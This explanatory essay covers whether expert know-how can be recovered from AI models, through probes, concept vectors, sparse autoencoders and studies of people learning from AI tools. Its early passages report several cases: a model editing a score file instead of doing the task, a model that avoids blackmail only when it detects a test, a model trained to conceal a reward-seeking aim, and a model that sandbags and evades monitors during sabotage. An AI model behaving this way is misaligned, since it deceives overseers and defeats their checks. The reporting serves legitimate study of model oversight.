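Some false explanations are ordinary mistakes. The nurse may say a pulse was 120 when it was 102, or a language model may miscopy the figure, and the doctor can find either mistake by checking the chart. A rationalization is harder to catch because the stated reason fits the chart and the nurse believes it herself. If she is hiding her real reason, for example that the patient she sent to the back of the queue was rude, she may also have prepared for the doctor's questions.

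Psychologists have trouble telling the last two apart in people, as the dispute over choice blindness shows. Researchers sometimes have better evidence about a model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score instead. The J-space contained "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, although its output gave no sign of this. Anthropic reads this as a sign of intent. It shows that the model's activity represented what sort of act this was, which makes an innocent mistake unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the model planned to deceive.

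A model can also behave well for reasons it doesn't state. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, and it never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" were in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who read only its output would have attributed its good behaviour to the wrong cause.

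Training can teach a model to hide a reason. Anthropic's researchers trained one to seek high scores from a scoring system with known quirks, such as favouring poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and penalised it for mentioning this aim. The model added such a verse about 85 percent of the time and did not reveal its aim when asked. The researchers found features for the quirks inside the model, and suppressing them cut the probability of the verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent at the point they examined. But they had planted the aim themselves and knew what to look for. Less deliberate training can have a similar effect. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, and that the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

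OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning, or chain of thought, than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

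OpenAI cautioned that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and drew about half as many flags for more serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can behave better and still be harder to check, which makes it riskier to take the good behaviour on trust.

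Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass the model's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more of the work before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expected other companies to extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

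OpenAI's tests measured whether a monitor can catch misconduct, not how well Astra explains a diagnosis. A chain of thought can help a monitor even when it leaves out some of the real reasons. But if later models do more of their work before they write, the written steps will teach a trainee less, even if the model conceals nothing. A hospital that had tested how reliable Sol's stated reasons were would have to test Astra's before relying on them. The nurse may be no more accurate about her own reasons, but a doctor who has worked with her for years doesn't have to relearn how far to trust her, as the hospital does with each new model.

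## Can a skill be found by looking inside the model?

A model's account of its reasons may be wrong, so an engineer might prefer to look at its calculations instead. The triage model's weights stay the same from one patient to the next, but the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, which researchers call its activity, change. Anyone who has the weights can record all of this activity for any patient, as often as they like.

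The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because they come without labels. One layer might produce 500 numbers for a man with chest pain, none of them labelled "short of breath" or "may be a heart attack". Researchers have several tools for finding something recognisable in such numbers. They have picked out concepts in a chess program, including some that surprised the world's best players, and a pattern behind a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, but they have not recovered either skill as a whole.

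### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to see whether a given concept can be read from it. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its triage model has anything that corresponds to "looks ill", which the nurse judges at a glance and can't define. The engineer would go about it like this:

1. For a few weeks, the nurse marks each new patient as looking ill or not. She doesn't have to explain her marks.
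2. The engineer runs those patients' records through the triage model and saves the activity of one layer, z₁ to z₅₀₀.
3. She trains a probe to give high scores to the patients the nurse marked. The probe is only a weighted sum, and the triage model itself doesn't change:

   score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀₀z₅₀₀ + b

4. She tries the probe on patients it hasn't seen.

Suppose the probe classifies 75 percent of these patients correctly, half of whom looked ill. The engineer can't yet conclude that the model has learned the concept. Patients who look ill often have low oxygen readings, so a probe trained directly on the records might do just as well. A probe trained on the activity of a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing, might also match it. With 500 adjustable numbers, the probe may also have fitted chance patterns in the data. She can check this by retraining it on shuffled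 copies of the nurse's marks and seeing whether it fails.

The probe is deliberately simple. The triage model can't add information about a patient that wasn't in his record, but its layers can rearrange what was there. A weighted sum succeeds only if the layers have already done most of the processing needed to identify who looks ill. If the engineer used a large network as her probe, it might do that processing itself, and she would learn little about the triage model from its success.

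The nurse in this example only has to recognise the patients. Like Polanyi's observer who knows a face but can't describe it, she can supply examples of a concept she can't state as a rule. A probe can therefore search for some tacit knowledge, as long as somebody can point to examples of it.

### Human concepts in a chess program

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of probes on a highly skilled model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. AlphaZero also has a search procedure that uses the network repeatedly to look ahead, but the researchers studied only the network.

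They didn't need anyone to mark the positions, because chess programmers had already turned many human concepts into formulas. The researchers took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores things like king safety and how freely the pieces can move. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on every layer of the network at many stages of its training. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

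AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but probes could read many human chess concepts from its activity, though seldom perfectly. Many of the probes did badly when given the raw position or the untrained network's activity, and probes trained on random labels failed completely. For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. After that point in training, scores rose quickly through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and levelled off in the later ones.

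The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between each side's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The best weights settled close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. When they predicted the evaluation from broader concepts, material (the total value of the pieces) mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility mattered only later.

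Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, had reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different stages, before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. He put the next improvement down mainly to a better understanding of king safety. It thus took a very strong player to see from the games roughly what the probes had found in the network.

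A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe of AlphaZero's network made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be taken as part of an exchange. They suspect that the network looks ahead a little, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to look ahead, because Stockfish keeps searching until the exchange is over.

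The human concepts fitted AlphaZero less well in its later layers and later in its training. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's activity as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. When the researchers split the activity into recurring patterns without a list of concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Probes are biased towards textbook knowledge, much as experts' explanations are, because people have to choose a concept before they can probe for it.

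### Concepts that nobody has named

Several of the same researchers then looked for what the probes had missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own choices. Its search compares lines of play, each a sequence of moves and replies, and it prefers one and rejects others. Every position along a line produces a list of activity in the network. The researchers searched for another list of numbers, v, that scores the preferred line higher than the rejected one at every step:

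v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the activity had only three numbers. After one move, it is (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. After the next move, it is (3, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 1). The list v = (0, 1, 0) works because it scores the preferred line higher both times, 5 to 3 and then 6 to 2. If v keeps scoring AlphaZero's preferred lines higher, it may represent something the program steers towards. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

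A real layer has up to 16,384 numbers, so many lists would meet these conditions. Schut and colleagues picked the one with the smallest total of absolute values, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which makes most of the entries zero, so they call it a sparse concept vector. They wanted a concept to be a minimal unit of knowledge, with nothing irrelevant attached.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker.

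Most of the vectors they found were useless because they represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that fitted the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students learned faster from the concept's positions. After 50 passes through a small set of them, a student performed as well on that concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

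Schut and colleagues also tested whether each concept was new to people. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one of the later layers, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always did better. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both stages.

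The novelty test is cleverer than asking someone whether an idea looks new, but it compares a concept with AlphaZero's internal representation of grandmasters' games. An idea that a grandmaster understands but rarely gets the chance to use could therefore pass as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Chess players can't interpret a concept vector, which is a list of numbers, so Schut and colleagues turned each surviving concept into puzzles, using positions where the vector accounted for AlphaZero's choice of plan. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

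| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal article prints the last score as 7 out of 15, but its reported gain of 6 points fits 7 out of 16. In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after.

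In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, where it helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black chases it away with a pawn and the bishop goes back to e3, apparently wasting a move. But a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count. White comes out ahead only because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Giving up the queen for a long-term advantage goes against what players learn as beginners. On this concept, the grandmaster went from 0 out of 4 puzzles to 2 out of 4.

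Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for this concept had in common. They described the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but warned that this description might be incomplete. One grandmaster called an idea in these puzzles "not natural". If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so even though nobody, including the researchers who found them, had put them into words.

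The evidence that they did is weaker than the table suggests. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that count includes puzzles shown a second time with solutions, so each score is based on only 12 or 16. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error, which measures how far chance could have shifted the average, of only 0.12. This looks too small, because whole-number gains with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still large enough that luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

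The more serious problem is that the researchers had no grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, a comparison they had made with the student networks. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may start to distrust the obvious move, which would raise the score whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it than weaker players, because they look for unobvious ideas all the time. The new puzzles might also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random.

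The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is usually a good standard, given how strong the program is, but a grandmaster who found an equally good move scored nothing. Some of the improvement may be in predicting AlphaZero rather than in playing chess. Researchers could separate the two by using a strong chess program to measure how much worse each grandmaster's move was than the best move. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

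### Sparse autoencoders and a blood test

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, a few of them active at a time. Unlike a probe, it needs no examples of a concept. An engineer would train one on the triage model as follows:

1. She records the 500 numbers of one layer's activity for a large number of patients.
2. The autoencoder turns each list of 500 into a much longer list of features, perhaps 10,000, and sets all but the strongest 30 or so to zero.
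3. It tries to rebuild the original numbers from those few. Each feature has its own fixed list of 500 numbers, d, and the autoencoder adds these lists up in proportion to each feature's strength, f:

   rebuilt z = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

4. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt numbers.
5. The engineer looks at the patients who activate a feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common.

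A layer may have to represent more things than it has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. Allowing only a few features to be active at once pushes the autoencoder to separate them again, though imperfectly. The rebuilding always loses some of the activity, and nobody knows in advance whether the lost part matters. The engineer also chooses how many features there will be, and with a different number she may find one feature where she previously had three. The features' names are her own guesses, and many features may not suggest a name.

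Goodfire, a company that develops methods for looking inside models, reported a medical use of these tools in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026). It studied Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights made by another company, Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from human DNA, including the chemical marks called methylation that help control which genes are active. Some of that DNA came from short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample.

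Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes could predict a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate at predicting which part of the genome it came from. The researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, because earlier work had linked methylation to the disease. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

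Fragment length reflects how cells package their DNA. Cells wind it around spools of protein, and a fragment of about 147 units is the stretch around one spool. Another 20 or so units link it to the next. The researchers found that Pleiades seemed to represent lengths near these values especially precisely. Blood from people whose cells are dying in an unusual way might contain more fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool.

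To see whether people could use the pattern without Pleiades, Goodfire built a readable classifier. The company calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gives 2,478 candidates. It kept 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data and combined them in a weighted sum. The training data came from 81 people at Oxford, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Goodfire tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

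The classifier scored an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.78 on the test. This is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 such pairs, and the classifier would have put about 122 of them in the right order. One patient could then change the AUROC by as much as 0.08, because a single patient can be in 13 of the pairs.

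The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 0.56 to 0.95, from barely better than guessing to excellent. Classifiers built the same way from methylation alone or from the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over better to new people, but the intervals overlap considerably (methylation's runs from 0.29 to 0.79), so a sample of 25 people is too small to confirm this. A classifier that combined all three kinds of measure reached 0.84. It did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it was not just detecting brain disease in general.

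Goodfire says its groups were small and narrow and calls the work an early proof of concept. It also says its tools show what the model's predictions depend on, but not whether that reflects the disease. For example, fragment length might depend on how a clinic handled its samples, and resampling the same 81 people can't rule this out.

Goodfire wrote in January that it was checking the result in larger groups. GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, reports that Prima Mente is trying out Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. According to the company, the full model has a success rate of 89 percent for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97 percent in combination with proteins that doctors already measure. These figures don't show that the 11 readable measures hold up, so the know-how that people can now read has been tested less than the full model.

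### When a readable concept is one the model uses

Goodfire's probes could read both methylation and fragment length, but the classifier seems to have depended mainly on length. The probes alone would have given the wrong idea of its skill. AlphaZero is a similar case. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates the mix of pieces on each side, from the network's early layers. They couldn't read it from the last layer of the network's main body, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, so it seems to have played no direct part in judging the position.

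McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) note in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the preprint of that study, that probing measures correlation, not causation. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a philosophical account of what more is needed. She starts from Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed tacit knowledge between two extremes. At one, a system looks up a written rule, and at the other, its behaviour merely fits the rule. For example, the behaviour of a network that tells cats from dogs fits the rule that cats have pointy ears, but if every cat in its pictures also has slit pupils, it fits that rule just as well. Davies held that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when something inside it plays the rule's role in producing its behaviour, even if nobody could read the rule off.

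Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something. The system must handle inputs that share a relevant meaning through one common internal cause. Those inputs must also share some physical property that triggers that cause. In the triage model, suppose some records mention "tight chest", others "pressure on chest" and others "chest pain". If one internal structure moves all three kinds of patient up the queue, then weakening it should move all of them down. If the model has memorised each phrase separately, weakening its response to one should not affect the other two. Both models could give identical answers, so an engineer could tell them apart only by changing something inside.

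Davies thought that networks would fail his third condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. For example, the "coffee" in "drinking coffee" produces slightly different numbers from the "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that modern language models place words with similar meanings close together, and that this closeness is enough to send them through similar processing. This relaxes Davies's condition, but an engineer cares about the common cause, which she can test for directly.

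Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They scrambled a language model's activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They edited the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city, and the change carried over to other sentences. One model, edited to put the tower in Berlin, mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding calls such evidence convincing but preliminary.

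It is also evidence about facts, which Ryle would call knowing that, not about skills. A few experiments have tested skills in the same way. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the grandmaster study, strengthened a concept vector in AlphaZero's activity and found that it played better on puzzles that matched the concept. Anthropic's researchers replaced the features that Claude used for adding, and the result changed. Goodfire's evidence is weaker because the company estimated each feature's effect from the slopes of the classifier's output and did not report testing those estimates by removing features.

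Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the researcher has named the concept correctly. Budding observes that people may be able to describe an important internal structure in a specialist vocabulary but not in everyday words, so whether it has a description depends partly on who is looking. For example, researchers found concepts in AlphaZero that earlier versions of the program could learn from, but nobody has a word for them yet.

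Looking inside can also reveal that a model's skill isn't what it seems. Budding recounts how researchers found in 2019 that an accurate image classifier recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. Ordinary testing had missed this because the test pictures came from the same collection.

### What nobody can do with a brain

Neuroscientists use probes too. They can train a classifier to tell from brain scans whether a person was looking at a picture of a face or a house. But the most common kind of scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of nerve cells. Electrodes record single cells, but they reach a tiny fraction of the brain, and surgeons seldom implant them except for medical reasons. Nobody can record everything that happens in the nurse's head as she looks at one patient, let alone 100,000.

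The hospital also can't bring back the nurse as she was in her second year, the way Schut and colleagues brought back an earlier version of AlphaZero. It can't switch off her sense of who looks ill, see which patients she ranks differently, and then switch it back on.

A complete record helps only if somebody can interpret it, though. The nurse's know-how can often be interpreted without special tools. A doctor can tell that she has a concept of looking ill because she uses the words and can point at the patient. Researchers have all of AlphaZero's numbers but still can't explain what most of its later layers do. They use probes and concept vectors to look for weighted sums, so they would miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form. Schut and colleagues also looked for one concept behind each plan, but a plan may combine several.

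Findings about one model may not hold for another, either. DeepMind trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of the trained networks put about 90 percent of their probability on one reply for Black, and two others put nearly as much on a different one. Many strong players consider the replies equally good. Nurses differ from each other too, but a hospital that retrains its model every year would have to repeat the whole investigation each time. It would also need the weights, which the owner of a closed model does not share.

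### Know-how that came from practitioners

Most of the know-how in these studies was never in a practitioner's head. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so it arrived independently at the human concepts that McGrath and colleagues found in it. Doctors had diagnosed the people whose blood Pleiades analysed, but not by measuring fragments of DNA. The studies show that researchers can get something out of a model by looking inside, but they are less helpful for judging whether anyone could find the nurse's know-how in a model trained on her decisions.

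Ludwig and Mullainathan's network comes closer, because they trained it on the decisions of real judges. But its weights only helped them make pairs of faces, and people still had to name the difference and check that it mattered.

Checking a concept found inside the model would be harder for triage than for chess. A concept from AlphaZero is worth having if it makes a weaker player stronger, whoever thought of it. But an engineer who wants to recover the nurse's own method has to know whether a concept found in the model is the nurse's or a stand-in for it. If the engineer trains a sparse autoencoder on the triage model, she may find a strong feature for men who arrive by ambulance with a fast pulse, and she could prove that the model depends on it by suppressing it. To learn that the feature stands in for the colour of a man's face, which his record omits, she would have to show the list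 of patients to the nurse, who might remember what they looked like.

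## Can people learn a skill from a model as they would from a master?

If a trainee can pick up a skill by working with a model, no engineer needs to find it inside the model, just as apprentices have always learned from masters without anyone looking inside the master's head. The test is what the trainee can do alone afterwards, and trials so far have had mixed results. Newer workers at a software company apparently kept some of what an AI tool had suggested to them, but school pupils and programmers who relied on a chatbot learned less than people who had no help.

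### What an apprentice gets

Suppose a new nurse spends three months beside the triage nurse. He handles real patients from the first day, starting with the easy ones. When he assigns the wrong triage level, she tells him while the patient is still there. She also watches him work, so she can notice mistakes he couldn't have asked her about, such as looking at the screen while patients sit down. She can then give him the next patient who moves stiffly and see whether he notices.

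Written instructions are a poor substitute for learning from a master. Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure, and none of them succeeded from written sources alone. Consulting a go-between who understood the design but had never got a laser working himself didn't help either. Even scientists who could consult a successful builder usually needed prolonged contact with him, and some of them still failed.

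A language model asked how to build a TEA laser is in much the same position as the go-between. Its training text may include every article on the subject, but it has never worked on a laser that failed to fire. The hospital's triage model has the opposite problem, since it can do the job but outputs only five probabilities. A trainee would want a teacher that has the experts' skill and can also put it into words. One way to get closer to such a teacher is to give a language model records of experts at work and ask it to write down what they are doing.

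### Guidance written from transcripts

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They used 700 conversations between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending at a pupil's mistake. For each mistake, they had the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert would have given. In one conversation, a pupil decides that if Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, he has 10 left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing the 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

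The researchers who collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors with cognitive task analysis, the method used to get a fuller account from a trauma surgeon. They turned the answers into a three-step scheme: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "careless" for the error or "provide a hint" for the strategy.

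Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o as many conversations as would fit into its input (320). They asked it to compare the novices' replies with the experts' and write out the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps. They also had it write two other versions of the guidance, one without any conversations and one with the conversations but in exactly three steps, like the interview scheme.

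They then recruited people online who had never tutored maths and gave each of them one set of guidance or none. After excluding those who ignored the instructions, they had between 85 and 99 people in each group. Everyone saw the same three example replies from experts and then answered five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring it was. The measure of success was the gap between expert and novice on the same mistake:

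gap = expert's score − novice's score

If the expert's reply scores 7 and the novice's scores 6, the gap is 1. A smaller gap is better.

| Guidance the novices read | Average gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Scheme from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from conversations, in its own format | −0.09 |

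The model's free-form guidance cut the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview scheme. If the two had been equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The individual gaps are uncertain by about ±0.7 points, so Cho and colleagues don't claim that the novices had caught up with the experts. A simpler analysis put the advantage at 0.41 to 0.44 points and found that the type of guidance accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the gaps, so knowing which guidance a novice had read would hardly help predict how good a particular reply was.

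The model's guidance had a 0.82-point advantage over the interview scheme in caring, but the researchers couldn't distinguish its advantage in usefulness from chance. The second step of the model's guidance is for the tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview scheme, encouragement is one option on a long list. A novice can follow the advice to start with praise without getting better at explaining subtraction.

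Another of their tests makes the gain look less like expertise in maths tutoring. They had GPT-4o write the replies, using either the guidance from the conversations or general tips on correcting students that two universities and colleges had published. The general tips did about as well overall. They did at least as well on caring, but the guidance from the conversations scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness. Cho and colleagues didn't give the general tips to the human novices, who might have gained just as much from them.

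The scores also deserve some caution. Eight people with experience of tutoring maths rated 40 of the replies. Their rankings had a correlation with the model's of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more to a pupil struggling with subtraction. The pattern was similar when xAI's Grok scored the novices' replies instead. This rules out a quirk of one company's model, but the scores could still reflect a weakness that language models share. No pupil saw the replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped pupils learn.

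Even so, the result agrees with what psychologists had found about experts' accounts of themselves. The tutors' replies showed them doing something useful that their interview scheme barely mentions. The method needs enough examples, since guidance from one to three conversations produced unstable results. It also needs a good model. When the researchers used Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, to repeat the test in which a model writes the replies, its guidance didn't help and the interview scheme did better.

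GPT-4o inferred all this from the transcripts and did not describe know-how stored in its own weights. The experiment came closest to testing that when GPT-4o wrote guidance without the conversations, drawing on whatever it had learned in training. That guidance did no better than the interview scheme. The study is therefore good evidence that language models can get know-how out of experts' records, but weak evidence that anyone can get it out of a model by asking.

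### Suggestions during the work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied something closer to an apprenticeship, which takes months of real work rather than a few minutes of reading guidance. They looked at a large American company that sells business software. Its customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small business owners by chat. An AI company trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on past chats, labelled with how well they had turned out, and gave extra weight to those of top-performing agents. During a chat, the resulting tool suggests replies and links to technical documents. Agents may ignore or edit the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

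The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the tool with those who didn't yet, using data on 5,172 people. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Managers chose who got it first, so the groups may have differed, but a small pilot in which the company assigned the tool at random gave similar results.

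The least skilled fifth of agents gained the most, resolving 36 percent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth didn't significantly speed up, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Newcomers who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that newcomers without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the wording of chats before and after the tool was introduced, and found signs that weaker agents had begun to write more like stronger ones.

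None of this proves that the newcomers had learned anything, since a person reading out good suggestions will sound skilled. But the tool sometimes broke down, as on 10 September 2020, when a software engineer crashed it with a test. During such outages, agents who had used the tool still finished their chats 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they got it. The gain was small if the outage came a month after an agent started using the tool and larger if it came after three months, as one would expect if people were gradually learning.

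The agents who gained during outages had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start. Agents who had often ignored them did no better in an outage than before they had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that an agent has to try a suggestion to find out how customers react to it. For example, recapping the problem before offering a solution may sound stilted to him until he sees that it works.

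This is the best evidence that people can learn a practical skill from a model while doing their jobs. But it rests on outages, which are rare, and customers may bring different problems during them. The researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents who were quick to follow suggestions may have been quicker learners anyway.

The tool was also being compared with rather poor teaching. Each manager met each agent once a week and could review only a few chats. Managers were often short of time and pointed out a bad number, such as a long average chat, without explaining how to improve it. The tool gave the agent specific advice at the moment it was needed. It would be harder for a tool to improve on the triage nurse's teaching, because she stands next to her trainee all day.

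*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which researchers randomly gave some customer service agents an AI assistant. These agents identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher customer ratings, but the assistant didn't improve how they resolved the problems. Like the maths novices, they seem to have gained mainly in how they dealt with people. The results cover agents with the assistant switched on, so they can't show what the agents had learned.

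### Learning from a stronger player

Professional Go players were already masters when a program surpassed them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program stronger than any human to compare the player's chance of winning with what it would have been after the program's choice.

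Professional Go players began to choose significantly better moves after programs overtook them. They also more often played moves that did not appear in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. However, every professional could study the programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without AI. Players could have improved partly by memorising the programs' usual openings, and because a program judged the moves, imitating programs would raise a player's score.

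Still, professionals compete without a computer, so whatever they learned from the program was in their own heads. These players learned without any explanation from the program, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles seem to have done. Their years of training helped them make sense of what they saw.

In chess, the strongest programs can't explain their play, so human experts interpret it. Top players employ "seconds", usually strong grandmasters, who use chess programs to prepare for matches. Matthew Sadler told The Gradient that a second's skill in a world championship is translating a program's output into something that the player can carry out from memory and a human opponent will find difficult. He also recalled how Peter Heine Nielsen, Magnus Carlsen's second, described arriving at an idea. AlphaZero favored one sort of position, so Carlsen's team guessed that it might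 favor another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play the resulting idea, so the team had apparently learned a principle that they could extend.

A beginner has no such team, but software that marks his blunders may be all he needs at first, as Sadler thinks it is for weak players. Intermediate players who have outgrown blunder checking but can't yet draw a lesson from a hundred computer games still need a human teacher.

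### When the help does the work

The support agents had to get on with their jobs, but students are there to learn, and a chatbot can prevent that by supplying the answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

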